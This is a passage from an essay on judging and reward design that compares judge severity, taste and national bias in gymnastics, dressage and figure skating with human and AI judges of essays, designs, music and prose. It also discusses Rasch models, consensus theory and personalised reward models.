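and the judge's overall marking score M is the square root of the average of m². A perfect judge scores 0, and a judge whose errors are always of the typical size scores 1. Suppose the typical error is 0.4 points at a control score of 5.0 and 0.1 points at 9.6. Marking 0.3 points too high then gives m = 0.75 for the weaker routine and m = 3 for the better one. Each apparatus has its own curve, since the pommel horse is harder to judge accurately than the vault.

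M combines severity with inconsistency. A judge whose m values average 0 with a standard deviation of 1 gets M = 1. So does a judge whose m values average −0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.8, because 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. A reward designer should report the average and the standard deviation separately, since subtracting a constant would improve the second judge's marks but not the first's.

FIG has less reason to separate severity from inconsistency, because it considers a judge who is always too strict to be misapplying its code of deductions, even if that judge ranks every gymnast correctly. It used to score judges on their rankings as well as their marks, but Mercier and Heiniger persuaded it to stop. They simulated 1,000 average judges marking the men's floor final at the 2016 Olympics. Depending on its settings, the ranking score either largely duplicated the marking score or penalised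 good judges whose small errors happened to change the order of two close medallists.

FIG also hand-picked "reference judges", whose marks could pull the final score away from the panel's if the two differed enough. In artistic gymnastics, Mercier and Heiniger found no significant difference in accuracy between reference judges and ordinary judges (p = 0.18). In the other disciplines that used reference judges, they were either indistinguishable from ordinary judges or less accurate. These results don't support giving reference judges extra power, although a non-significant difference doesn't prove that the two groups are equally accurate. Mercier and Heiniger recommended keeping the reference judges as additional panel members but removing their special influence. Reward designers who treat one trusted expert's marks as the correct answers should first check that the expert is more accurate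 than the others.

The weakness of the whole program is its reliance on the median. If eight judges miss that a dance lags behind the music and the ninth notices, the ninth gets the bad marking score. Mercier and Heiniger acknowledge this, and regard the score as much more trustworthy over hundreds of performances than over one final. That is reasonable if the majority is usually right and its errors vary from one performance to the next, but adding performances does not correct for a fault that most judges always overlook.

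### Severity in human labels and AI judges

AI developers have rarely applied such corrections to their own data. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the Rasch model to 6,312 ratings that OpenAI had collected while training systems to summarise text. Fifteen people had rated news summaries from 1 to 7 on accuracy, coherence, coverage and overall quality. On raw averages, T5, a model trained on example summaries, ranked above all the systems trained with human feedback. After the correction, two of those systems ranked above both T5 and the summaries written by people. One reason was that the larger of the two had been marked by unusually severe judges, including one who also kept to the middle of the scale.

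Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish's study is weak evidence that the corrected ranking is right. They could not estimate a single model covering all the systems, so they fitted a separate one for each. Severity has no natural zero, so estimates from separate fits are comparable only if something ties their zero points together. They also had no independent measure of quality to check the new ranking against, and they describe the work as a proof of concept. The study does show that which system comes out best can depend on how one models the judges.

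AI judges can differ in severity much more than trained people do. Sunkavalli's main test used practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam, marked from 0 to 1,000. Of the twelve AI judges, the most lenient, Llama 3.3 70B, averaged 30 points above the human scores, and the most severe, Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 189 points below them, a range of 219 points. Yet every judge's scores correlated with the human scores at between 0.47 and 0.56, so correlation, the usual check of an AI judge, would have made the twelve look almost interchangeable. On a set of English essays, two trained people differed in average severity by at most 1 percent of the scale, while the AI judges' averages spanned 15 to 33 percent of it.

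A judge's average severity can be corrected using a small sample of human-scored essays. Sunkavalli measured each AI judge's average difference from the human scores on such a sample and subtracted it from the judge's other scores. The typical error fell from 191 points to 167 with ten sample essays and to 160 with a hundred. Most of the error therefore had other causes, including the limited reliability of the human scores. With a pass mark of 600, the AI judge Nova Lite wrongly failed 56 percent of all essays before the correction. Afterwards it wrongly failed 10 percent and wrongly passed 16 percent. A constant correction also misses any severity that varies with essay quality. On two of the four English essay sets, AI judges were harsher on strong essays than on weak ones, and on another set they were harsher on weak essays.

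An AI judge can drift suddenly when one model version replaces another. When Sunkavalli replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, scores for the same essays fell by an average of 133 points. If a designer made that change halfway through training a robot, its later dances would seem to have become much worse. For four of the five version changes in the study, scoring a fixed set of 20 essays with both versions gave at least an 86 percent chance of detecting the change. The fifth shifted scores by only 19 points, and detecting it took about 100 essays.

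Sunkavalli's evidence on halo is less clear. An initial comparison suggested that AI judges showed more halo than people, but a second comparison, which used the same essays and criteria for both, suggested that AI judges showed less. Asking for the mark on each criterion in a separate request roughly halved the halo for six cheaper models.

*Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) compared nine language models with human annotators of hate speech. All nine models were less severe than the median human annotator. A high mark in this study means a more hateful comment, so lower severity means labelling comments as hateful more readily. When the researchers reversed the order of the questions, the four least capable models became significantly less likely to label comments as hateful. For GPT-OSS 120B, the odds of choosing the next more hateful answer fell by almost half.

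Agreement among the models also hid a fault in the scale. They agreed fairly well on the question about violence, but their thresholds were out of order, so some of the middle answers were not the most likely answer at any level of hatefulness. Merging some of the five answers would probably be better than treating them all as distinct levels.

An AI judge can mark about as severely as a human. *Judging the Judges* (2026), a conference paper that shares its main title with the gymnastics study, reports a language model that matched a human expert's overall severity on English essays. Sunkavalli found that a judge's severity changed with the collection of essays and even with the format of the marking scheme, so designers need to measure severity on their own task.

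### What pairwise choices cancel

Asking judges to choose between two dances removes severity without any statistical model. Suppose judge j's mark for a dance is the sum of its quality q, the judge's taste for it u_j, any bias b_j and a random error e, minus the judge's severity s_j. If the judge prefers whichever dance would get the higher mark, the choice between A and B depends on

[q(A) − q(B)] + [u_j(A) − u_j(B)] + [b_j(A) − b_j(B)] + [e(A) − e(B)]

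The severity s_j cancels because it lowered both marks equally. In the two-judge example, the strict judge prefers B to A and the lenient one prefers B to C. Neither judge has said that C is better than A, so the false two-point lead never enters the data.

Comparing a judge's marks for two dances does not remove the effects of favouritism, taste or inconsistency. If a judge adds three points to a tango because a former pupil choreographed it, and adds nothing to a waltz, all three points count in the comparison. A taste for high kicks affects the comparison whenever one dance has more kicks than the other. Inconsistency can reverse the choice when the dances are close. Severity cancels only if it is the same for both dances. A judge who grows stricter between the first recording and the second will favour the first. A judge who deducts twice as much as others for bad timing will favour the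 dance with better timing, but this is really a difference of taste, even if it looks like strictness in the marks.

Cancelling severity usually does no harm when training a policy, since lowering every dance's reward by the same amount doesn't change which dance is best. It is a problem when the designers need an absolute standard, because they can't tell from comparisons whether the better of two dances is good enough. For example, the robot might be allowed to perform in public only when a dance deserves at least a 7.

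### When a judge has a different scale

The main objection to these methods is that they assume one shared scale of quality. The model allows judges to differ in how severely and how consistently they mark, but if a judge thinks that different qualities make a dance good, the model can only treat that judge's marks as a poor fit.

Suppose the robot performs two precise, cautious dances and two risky, untidy ones, and eight judges give all four a 7. The ninth judge loves risk and gives the cautious dances a 5 and the risky ones a 9. Their average is also 7, so the model estimates almost no difference in severity, but each of their marks is about two points from its prediction. A careless judge who gave one 5 and one 9 within each pair would have errors of the same size. A designer who removed judges with large errors would remove both, and would lose the only judge on the panel who values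 risk.

Showing the judges the same recordings again separates a stable taste from carelessness, as it does for a split vote on two dances. In Sunkavalli's repeated scores from AI judges, the judges' stable disagreements about particular essays accounted for almost twice as much variance as the differences between repeats. A model that attributed all the leftover disagreement to inconsistency would therefore be wrong about most of it. But a stable disagreement may not reflect taste, since a judge might misread the same sentence in the same way every time.

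Large residuals are hard to interpret for groups as well. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, fitted separate Rasch models to eight human judges and 17 AI judges of 1,600 summaries. The two groups' estimates of quality correlated at 0.37. The sizes of their residuals correlated at only 0.15 across summaries and criteria, so the marks that the model failed to explain were mostly for different summaries or criteria. AI judges had the most trouble with factual consistency, and human judges with coherence. Cong and colleagues caution that a large residual may reflect disagreement between judges, a poorly fitting model or structure that the model leaves out. A difference of taste would be one example of such structure.

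Defenders of the Rasch approach reply that poor fit is useful information. Sachdeva and Boudol describe it as a reason to examine the judges, the questions or the concept being measured, and advise against adjusting the model until the problem disappears. This is a good answer when one judge disagrees with an otherwise united panel, but it works less well for the waltz that five judges marked 9 and four marked 5. If the panel splits like this over many dances, all nine judges may fit the model about equally badly, so none stands out, and the estimated quality falls between the two opinions and represents neither. Some newer models therefore give each group of like-minded judges its own scale, as *Modeling Multi-Rates Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT* (2026) does for judgments of racism in texts.

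Dressage, in which riders guide horses through set movements, shows that a sport with trained judges and written guidelines can have this problem. Heiniger and Mercier (2018) extended their gymnastics method to eight sports in a companion paper, also called *Judging the Judges*. In the other seven, including figure skating, judges agreed more closely as performances approached perfection. In dressage, they agreed most about average performances and disagreed more as performances got better. Heiniger and Mercier suggest that dressage judges differ on what makes a performance above average, although vague guidelines or an unwillingness to follow them could also explain the pattern. If the judges do differ on this, the median is a poor control score for the best riders, and a judge whose mark is far from it may not have made a mistake.

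## Differences of taste among experts

If dressage judges want different things from an excellent ride, correcting for severity won't make their marks agree. A disagreement is a difference of taste if the judges disagree in the same way when they see the work again, features of the work predict which judges will like it, and the gap remains after correcting for severity. If the judge who gave the robot's risky dances a 9 and its cautious ones a 5 scored new dances the same way, the disagreement would meet all three conditions.

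Favouritism can meet these conditions too. A judge who always adds three points for a former pupil's choreography is stable and predictable, and may be no more lenient than anyone else about other dances. Rewarding risk is different because risk may count towards a dance's quality, while the choreographer's name should not. No statistical test can make this distinction, so the designers have to specify which features count before they call a pattern taste.

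### Testing for one standard or several

Anthropologists face a similar problem when they want to know what a community believes, for example which illnesses are contagious, but have no answer key and don't know whom to trust. In 1986 the anthropologists Kimball Romney and Susan Weller and the psychologist William Batchelder published cultural consensus theory, which uses agreement among the respondents to estimate both. It assumes that each question has one answer for the whole community. Respondent i knows that answer with probability D_i, the respondent's competence, and otherwise guesses. On questions with two possible answers, respondents i and j then agree with probability

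(1 + D_i × D_j) / 2

How much two judges agree beyond chance depends only on how competent each of them is. One can therefore estimate each judge's competence from a table of who agrees with whom, and give the more competent judges more weight.

Suppose nine judges choose between pairs of dances, and each has a competence of 0.8. Any two agree on 82 percent of the pairs, which is 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The test for a single standard uses the eigenvalues of the nine-by-nine table of these numbers. Each eigenvalue measures how much of the agreement a separate pattern explains. The largest is 5.76 and the others are zero, though random variation would make the others somewhat larger in real data. By convention, a single standard is plausible if the largest eigenvalue is at least three times the next. If five judges follow one standard and four follow an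 unrelated one, the two largest are 3.20 and 2.56, so the panel fails the test.

The ratio misses a split if the four judges want the exact opposite of what the five want. A single pattern then explains everything, and the largest eigenvalue is 5.76 again. But the four now have a competence of −0.8, which cannot be a probability of knowing the answer, so analysts also check for negative competences. In 2012 Royce Anders and Batchelder extended the model to several groups, each with its own answer key, and estimated the groups and the answers together.

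In 1979, the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for combining clinicians' conflicting assessments of patients. It assumes that each item has one true label, so it cannot represent two standards of taste, and that each judge has fixed error rates. The algorithm estimates the true labels, uses them to estimate every judge's error rates, uses those rates to improve the labels, and repeats until nothing changes. This is a sensible way to decide whether the robot's foot landed on the beat. When judges differ in taste, however, it can count a minority's votes as evidence for the opposite label. Suppose four judges call a dance bad 90 percent of the time when the other five call it good, and good 90 percent of the time when the five call it bad. The algorithm will treat the majority's view as the truth, and each "bad" from one of the four will then multiply its estimated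 odds that the dance is good by nine.

A mixture model allows different groups of judges to have different rewards. With two groups, for example, analysts estimate a reward for each group and the probability that each judge belongs to each group. They choose the number of groups by checking how well the model predicts choices left out of the fitting. If a model with two groups predicts those choices no better than a model with one, the data provide no evidence of a second taste.

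A simpler check is to see which judges' residuals rise and fall together. The residuals for each dance sum to zero, so even if nine judges' errors are purely random, their residuals will have pairwise correlations of about −0.13. A slight negative correlation is therefore not evidence of opposed tastes. Distinct groups of judges whose residuals are positively correlated are better evidence of differing tastes, especially if a feature such as the number of kicks predicts those residuals.

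Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *TASTE*, looked for a different sign of factions, majority cycles, in which most judges prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Two panels of five professional designers ranked AI-generated posters, logos and other designs in sets of four, with 80 sets for each of nine criteria. Random rankings would produce a cycle in 21 percent of sets, but the observed rates were between 6 and 15 percent. The researchers concluded that the designers share one weak order, with noise in their rankings, and ruled out factions.

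The low rates of cycles are good evidence against random ranking, but they don't rule out two factions on a panel of five. If three designers always rank one way and two another, the three outvote the two on every pair, so no cycle appears. In each panel, one designer disagreed with the others on most criteria. That designer may have been careless or had a different taste. Ranking the same set twice would have helped to distinguish the two, but no designer did so.

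### How much writers, designers and musicians disagree

Two experts choosing between the same two works would agree half the time if they both guessed. Zhu and colleagues' rank correlations imply that two of their designers ordered a pair of images the same way 55 percent of the time for colour harmony and 61 percent for whether the text matched the brief. In *DesignPref* (Peng, Bigham and Wu, 2025), 20 designers compared the same 600 pairs of app screens, and two designers agreed on 62 percent of the pairs on average. Human experts who compared stories for *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) agreed 77 to 85 percent of the time.

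Writers can agree more than designers without having more uniform tastes, because agreement also depends on how different the works are. In the story study, every pair compared a story from a specially trained model with one from a small baseline model, so many of the choices may have been easy. The effect is clearest in music. *What Do Audio-Language Judges of Generated Music Listen For?* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) analysed 14 music experts' ratings of 2,748 clips from 31 AI music generators. An individual expert's ratings correlated with the average of the others' at 0.61 across all clips, but at only 0.25 among clips from the same generator. The experts largely agreed on which generators were good, but agreed much less on which of a generator's clips was best.

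Training a reward model requires the harder of these judgments, because training a policy means comparing its outputs with each other. The lower correlation therefore better indicates how much guidance experts can give. But it doesn't prove that the experts' tastes differ. Clips from one generator are closer in quality, so the same amount of inconsistency would also lower the correlation.

The choice of judges can change which literary prose is preferred. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked 28 writers from leading US graduate programmes and 516 college-educated general readers to compare pairs of short passages in the style of 50 well-known authors. One passage in each pair was by a trained writer and the other by an AI model. When the model was given only instructions and examples, the odds ratios imply that the trained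 writers preferred its prose about 27 percent of the time and the general readers about 57 percent. After the researchers fine-tuned a model on an author's complete works, the trained writers preferred the AI passage 58 percent of the time and the general readers 70 percent.

The trained writers also agreed with one another far more than general readers did. Their kappa on writing quality (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement) was 0.41 for the instructed models and 0.67 for the fine-tuned ones, compared with 0.08 and 0.12 among general readers. Some of the experts' agreement probably comes from a shared dislike of clichés, which helped to explain why they marked down the instructed models. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) similarly reports that experts justify their choices by narrative voice, characters' inner lives, imagery and syntax. One would expect features like these to predict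 a difference of taste.

Other published figures for agreement between experts are mostly lower. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) lists several, including kappas of 0.27 for a story's coherence, 0.44 for voice and 0.66 for theme. When seven joke writers rated how funny 80 texts were, their agreement was 0.40 on Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Across 48 studies of reviewers assessing manuscripts, the mean kappa was 0.17.

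However, judges can share an overall preference even when their kappa is low. In *Verifier-Guided Twelve-Tone Composition* (2026), five composers and theorists compared 24 pairs of short scores. Overall they preferred the full version of the system, yet their kappas ranged from −0.13 to 0.03. If every judge prefers one system 70 percent of the time, but their choices are independent from pair to pair, two judges will agree on 58 percent of pairs. This is the agreement expected by chance, so kappa is zero. The judges' choices then show which system they prefer but give almost no information about which piece in a given pair is better.

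Some researchers have found that experts agree closely. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) quotes a 2004 study by Baer, Kaufman and Gentile that reported "an extremely high level of interrater agreement" on the creativity of teenagers' essays, poems and stories. The choice of statistic may explain part of the contrast, since research on creativity often reports the reliability of a panel's average. If ten judges' marks correlate at only 0.3 with one another, their average still has a reliability of 0.81.

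Selection can also raise agreement. The 36 writing experts in *RAVEL* (2026) reached a kappa of 0.71 when they scored AI-generated texts. Before releasing the data, the researchers had the five experts who agreed most with the others re-check every annotation, which may have removed unusual tastes along with careless marks.

Disagreement counts as taste only if it is stable, and few of these studies tested that. The best evidence comes from *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (Peng, Bigham and Wu, 2026), a follow-up that reports the same agreement figures for 20 people and 600 pairs of screens. It describes the participants more modestly, as ranging from students with one design course to people with design jobs. Thirteen of them returned to 106 pairs that had split the group almost evenly, and kept 92.7 percent of their choices. But they could see their earlier choices,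 which makes people less likely to change their minds.

The experts also explained each choice in writing. The researchers split the design tasks into two halves and scored how often each person stressed readability over visual polish in each half. The two scores correlated at 0.92. The correlation was 0.84 for simple versus complete screens and 0.53 for light versus dark themes. The typical calculation included only seven people. People have stable ways of explaining their preferences, but it is less certain that their choices are as stable, because a person who always talks about readability may still choose erratically.

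### How well reward models predict experts

| Judgments to predict | Best model not trained on such data | Best model trained on it |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit votes on stories | 73% | 78% |
| Writing quality, mostly expert choices | 65% | 74% |
| Majority of five designers on graphic design | 54% | 61% |
| Individual designers on app screens | 58% | 60% |

The Reddit result comes from *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained reward models on 43,827 pairs of stories by members of a writing forum, keeping only pairs with a gap of at least 25 percent in upvotes. Upvotes measure popularity, not expert judgment, so a model that scores 78 percent has learned which stories are clearly more popular with Reddit users.

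Most of the second row comes from expert choices. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, trained a reward model on 1,000 AI-written paragraphs and professional writers' edits of them, assuming that each edit was an improvement. The model's 74.3 percent accuracy is an average over five datasets. It scored 99.8 percent on one that mainly required telling human writing from AI writing, and without that dataset the average falls to 67.9 percent. When both passages were by people, one by an award-winning author and the other by a student imitating that author, the model chose correctly 67.3 percent of the time.

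Nine professional writers then ranked new AI drafts and revisions. When the model's scores for two texts differed by half a point or less on a 10-point scale starting at 1, an individual writer preferred the higher-scoring text only 55 percent of the time. The figure was 80 percent when the scores differed by more than three points. So the model can direct a policy away from bad prose, but its ranking of two similar drafts is a poor guide to which one a particular expert would like. The model also measures only some of what readers object to. *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025) found that the model's scores had a correlation of 0.25 with judgments of whether news articles were "slop", and 0.15 on a second set of texts.

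Reward models do worse without easy cues such as obvious errors or large differences in length. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested models on 1,800 pairs of creative texts that lacked these cues, and four standard reward models averaged 52.7 percent. That average is a little uncertain because two of the four have identical English scores in seven of the eight genres, which looks like a copying error. The study also reports 81.8 percent for reward models that write out their reasoning first, but only the best of three such models reached that score, on the English texts. The other two scored 57 and 63 percent. Fein and colleagues found that written reasoning lowered their own model's score to 72 percent, so it doesn't reliably help.

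For graphic design, the model trained by Zhu and colleagues predicts the panel roughly as well as a fellow designer would. The model scores 61.1 percent, and one designer matches the majority of the other four about 60 percent of the time, if a tie counts as half. The second figure follows from the panel's votes, which split three to two on 46.6 percent of pairs, four to one on 36.1 percent and five to none on 17.3 percent. Zhu and colleagues give a typical designer a higher score, 74.1 percent, because they compared each designer with a majority that included the designer's own vote. On that measure, designers choosing at random would score 69 percent.

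### Reward models that represent taste

A pooled reward gives each dance one number, whoever is watching. The smallest change is to predict how the judges will split. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, trained AI judges to state the probability p that a randomly chosen person would prefer answer B to answer A. For each pair, training needs only one person's choice y, which is 1 for B and 0 for A, and the AI judge earns a reward of

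1 − (p − y)²

If 70 percent of people prefer B, an AI judge that always answers 1 receives an average reward of 0.70, while one that answers 0.7 receives 0.79, the highest possible average. The judge therefore does best by reporting the true split, even though it never sees more than one vote on a pair.

This training reduced the mean squared error of one model's predictions from 0.116 to 0.076, but rescaling the untrained model's probabilities reduced it to 0.084. On a second model, the gap was larger, with an error of 0.089 after training and 0.117 after rescaling. The main weakness is that the "people" were another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answering in randomly chosen personas. The results show that the method can recover a distribution, but they don't show whether it can do so for expert taste.

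A predicted split also leaves out who is on each side. Five judges may prefer the tango to the folk dance and five may prefer the waltz to it, and the designers can't tell whether they are the same five. Adding the judge to the reward model's inputs keeps that information:

r_j(A) = r(A) + u_j(A)

Here r(A) is the part of the reward that all judges share, and u_j(A) is judge j's taste, which the model learns from that judge's own choices. For the judge who liked high kicks, u_j would be 0.09 marks for each kick. A group variable works the same way but with one taste for each group, so it needs less data from each judge.

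In the 2025 study of app screens, Peng and colleagues used the simplest method, fitting a separate model to each designer. Trained on 360 choices from one designer, these models predicted 60.2 percent of that designer's other choices. A pooled model trained on all 7,200 choices predicted 57.5 percent. The personal models' advantage depended on data about whether the designer had called a screen "better" or "much better". Without it, they predicted only 57.2 percent.

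In *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation*, Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) gave an AI judge past scores either from the expert it had to imitate or from other experts. For most criteria and model sizes, the judge matched the expert better when given that expert's own scores. This is weaker evidence about taste, because the experts also differed in their average scores, and copying one expert's severity would improve the match too.

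A new user has no history to learn from. In *Personalized Reward Modeling for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025), a model infers the user's criteria from a few chosen and rejected images, writes them out in words, and judges new images by them. *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (2026) instead gives an image reward model information about the user and reports better predictions than existing reward models.

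Peng and colleagues (2026) describe a new user as a weighted mixture of earlier users. For example, two earlier users might start with equal weight. If the new user is shown two dances and picks the risky one, which the first earlier user would pick with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.3, Bayes' rule raises the first user's weight to 0.75. The software then selects the next pair to show, choosing the one that should most reduce uncertainty about the weights. After eight answers, this method correctly predicted 62.05 percent of the new user's other choices, more than any other method they tested, including a language model that first wrote down the user's criteria (57.98 percent).

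Very little of that success came from adapting to the user's taste. The method scored 61.12 percent before the user had given any answers, when it weighted all earlier users equally. That is higher than the 60.2 percent of the personal models from 2025, which suggests that a better pooled model can help more than personalisation, although the two studies may have tested on different pairs. In a live trial, 12 new users chose screens picked by the personalised method in 60 percent of comparisons, against 51 percent for screens picked by a language model that had read the user's description of their preferences. But only the personalised method used earlier users' choices, so a fair test of personalisation would also have included the same method with equal weights.

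Designers can also decide whose taste should count, whereas a pooled reward reflects whoever happened to supply the data. In Gordon, Patel and colleagues' *Jury Learning* (2022), a model learns to predict each judge's verdicts, and the designer allocates seats on a jury to judges with chosen characteristics. The software repeatedly draws judges to fill those seats, averages their predicted verdicts each time, and reports the median of the averages.

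The 2025 study of literary prose shows how much the makeup of the jury can matter. A jury of twelve general readers would prefer the instructed models' passages 57 percent of the time on average. If trained writers held four of the seats, the figure would fall to 47 percent, and the jury would favor the human passages. Jury learning makes such a reversal visible, but it doesn't determine how many seats trained writers should get.

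### When apparent taste is noise or carelessness

With few judges, any of these methods can find tastes that don't exist. Nine judges can be split into two groups in 255 ways, and by luck some split will fit the marks better than no split. An analyst who checks twenty features of the dances against each judge's residuals runs 180 tests, and about nine will pass the usual 5 percent threshold even if all the residuals are random. So a supposed taste has to predict marks for dances that weren't used to find it.

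Shrinkage reduces the error from having few marks per judge. It pulls each judge's estimated taste towards the panel's average, and pulls less as evidence accumulates. Suppose judges' taste for risk varies with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and a judge's mark for a single dance varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1 point. If a judge has marked four risky dances an average of one point higher than expected, the best estimate of that judge's taste for risk is 0.5 points. If the same average held over 36 dances, the estimate would be 0.9. A model that fits each judge separately, without shrinkage, would estimate a full point in both cases.

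The form of the question can create disagreement too. The app-screen studies offered no "equal" option, so participants who saw no difference still had to choose, and their guesses count as conflicting preferences. Chua and colleagues' study let participants accept several chatbot answers to a prompt. The answers in one of the three positions had the most support on only 14 of 107 prompts, but a majority of participants accepted them on 73 prompts. If participants could have chosen only their favourite, those answers would have looked like a minority taste.

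A reward model can predict a judge's choices accurately even if the judge has no taste. Music Flamingo, one of the AI judges that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested, chose the second clip in 99 percent of pairs, so a personal reward model could predict its choices almost perfectly without learning anything about music. People's careless habits are less extreme, but a model fitted to each judge separately will also learn those habits as if they were part of the judge's point of view. Swapping the order of the clips exposes a preference for the second one, but a habit that follows some feature of the work, such as preferring longer stories because they look more thorough, is harder to tell from taste.

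Personalisation also removes a check on each judge. *MuQ-Eval* (2026), which offers a personalised evaluator of AI-generated music, warns that it could reinforce aesthetic biases. If a choreographer favours dances that resemble their own work, a reward fitted to their choices will train the robot to imitate such dances, and the other eight judges' choices will not offset that preference. The same problem arises with the tango by a former pupil of four of the judges. A pooled reward dilutes those judges' extra three points with the other five judges' marks, but a personal reward for one of the four would include all three points.

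## Bias towards a favoured competitor

In the free dance at the 2026 Olympics, the French judge put the American couple 7.71 points behind the French couple. Five of the other eight judges had the Americans ahead. The French judge may have favoured compatriots, valued a style of ice dance that French skaters learn, or known the couple well enough to notice merits that others missed. One set of marks isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

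A mark is biased if the skater's nationality changes it while the performance stays the same. A judge who would mark a Canadian couple just as highly for skating the same way is showing a taste for that kind of skating rather than a bias. The case is less clear when a judge knows more about a compatriot than about other skaters. The economists Dennis Aigner and Glen Cain pointed out in 1977 that cautious evaluators mark people down when they are unsure of their quality. A judge who has watched a compatriot for years is less unsure, and so gives a higher mark even without wanting to help. This is still a bias if judges are supposed to mark only the performance in front of them.

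Shared taste is a plausible explanation because a country's skaters and judges usually come up through the same clubs and national competitions. *The Impact of Age on Nationality Bias and Cultural Proximity Bias* (Scholten, Schneemann and Deutscher, 2020) found that ski-jumping judges gave better marks to compatriots and to jumpers from a similar cultural background. Shared taste could explain this, but so could goodwill towards neighbouring countries.

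*Patriotic bias in sports judging* (Braeunig, 2025) compared skating with snowboarding, whose athletes and judges mix internationally from early in their careers. At the 2022 Olympics, skating judges raised their compatriots' marks by 0.12 standard deviations and snowboarding judges by 0.01. This difference is weak evidence that a shared upbringing causes the bias. National federations nominate skating judges, who therefore have a reason to please them, while the international ski federation appoints snowboarding judges directly. There were also only eight snowboarding judges, and their scores had a standard deviation of 28 points out of 100, so almost any bonus would be small when measured in standard deviations.

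### Comparing judges on the same performance

Without a ground truth, the usual stand-in for a performance's quality is what the other judges gave it. Liu and Shen, like many researchers before them, fit the model

mark = λ_p + α_j + β × C + error

Here λ_p is the general level of marks for performance p, α_j is judge j's usual leniency, C is 1 if the judge and the skater come from the same country and 0 otherwise, and β is the compatriot premium. Suppose a judge who usually marks 0.4 points above the other judges gives a compatriot 8 when the others average 7. The premium on that performance is 0.6 points.

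The premium is a gap between judges, so it would also be positive if the rest of the panel undervalued the skater. If every judge on the panel favours the same skater, λ_p absorbs the favouritism and β does not reflect it.

Another approach is to compare a skater's results with and without a compatriot on the panel. This measures the effect on the outcome, including anything other judges add as a favour to their colleague. But federations that can choose where to send judges may send them where their skaters are improving, and those skaters would have done better anyway. The major championships and the Olympics avoid this problem because a random draw decides which federations supply judges. Liu and Shen estimate that, at these events, having a compatriot judge in both segments moves a skater up by about three quarters of a place, in fields that average 30 starters. The random draw makes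 it possible to attribute the improvement to the judge's presence, but not to tell whether the judge acts from loyalty or taste.

### The premium and the random start order

The ISU stopped keeping judges' marks anonymous in 2016. Liu and Shen collected data from the ten seasons since, covering 172 competitions, 23,254 performances and 620 judges. For each judge, they calculated the score a performance would have received if the whole panel had marked it as that judge did. They expressed this score as a percentage of the season's highest score in the same discipline and segment, leaving out the top skater.

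On this scale, judges marked compatriots 1.73 percent higher than the rest of the panel did. With a reference of 200 points, that adds about 3.5 points to the judge's own total and about 0.4 to a plain average of nine judges. The premium was around 2.7 percent in ice dance and between 1.2 and 1.5 percent in the men's and women's events. In singles skating, judges gave a larger premium for step and choreographic sequences than for jumps and spins. The premium tends to be largest where judges have the most discretion, but discretion leaves room for both taste and favouritism.

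To separate the two, Liu and Shen used competitions, mostly junior ones, where an open draw sets the start order of the first segment. Under a random draw, skaters whose style their compatriots prefer cannot systematically start earlier. Yet the premium was 1.99 percent for the first starter and 1.29 percent for the last, with an average of 1.64 percent.

Their explanation is that judges act strategically. When a compatriot competes early, the judge does not know how the rest of the field will score, and so cannot tell how big a bonus it would take to change the placings. By the end of the segment, the judge can see whether a bonus would help and how big it has to be.

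The test also puts an upper limit on how much taste can explain. If taste and familiarity add the same amount at every start position, they add at most 1.29 percent, the premium of the last starter. At least 0.35 of the 1.64 percent, about a fifth, must then have another cause. The share could be larger, since some or all of the 1.29 percent could be favouritism too.

The estimate of a fifth is imprecise. The gap between first and last starters is 0.70 with a standard error of 0.19, so a tenth or a third would also fit the data. The bound also holds only if taste and familiarity have the same effect throughout the event, which a random draw doesn't guarantee. Early on, judges have few performances to compare with and may lean more on what they already know about a skater. Familiarity would then raise early marks more than late ones, and the premium would fall without any strategic marking.

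Strategy also doesn't clearly predict that the premium will fall with start position, because a judge who knows exactly what a compatriot needs might give a bigger premium late in the event. In the second segments, the premium on grades of execution did not fall with start position, and Liu and Shen say the reason is not obvious. The test is therefore good evidence against a fixed taste as the whole explanation, but weaker evidence that judges act deliberately.

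### The penalty on close rivals

How judges treat their compatriots' rivals is harder to explain innocently. Liu and Shen count two skaters as close rivals if they come from different federations and start within three places of each other. This definition works best in the second segment, where the leaders skate last, so skaters who start close together are usually competing for similar places. Scores appear after each performance, so a judge knows whether a compatriot who has already skated can still do well.

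| When the rival skates in the second segment | Judge's mark for the rival, compared with the panel |
|---|---|
| Before the compatriot | −0.26% |
| After the compatriot, who is still in contention | −0.26% |
| After the compatriot, who is out of contention | +0.01% |

A compatriot is "in contention" if they are in the top three of the segment so far and were in the top eight after the first segment. If the penalty came from a dislike of the rival's style, it should not disappear when the compatriot is no longer in contention. A contrast effect, in which a judge who has just watched an excellent compatriot finds the next skater dull, could produce the penalty in the second row, but it can't explain the first row, where the compatriot has not skated yet.

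The main weakness is that compatriots who are out of contention tend to be weaker skaters, as do their neighbours in the start order, so the rows partly compare different levels of skating. Even so, this is the best evidence in the study that judges act strategically, because the penalty varies with the compatriot's prospects.

Each judge's penalty is small, but several judges can penalise the same skater. On average, 2.4 of the judges scoring a performance have a compatriot among the skater's close rivals. When there are three or four such judges in the second segment, their penalties add up to 36 to 48 percent of the premium that one judge gives a compatriot. The true figure is probably higher, because start order is an imperfect guide to which skaters are close rivals.

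### National bias in gymnastics

In *National Bias of International Gymnastics Judges during the 2013–2016 Olympic Cycle*, Heiniger and Mercier (2018) expressed the premium, like their marking score, as a multiple of the typical error at that level of performance.

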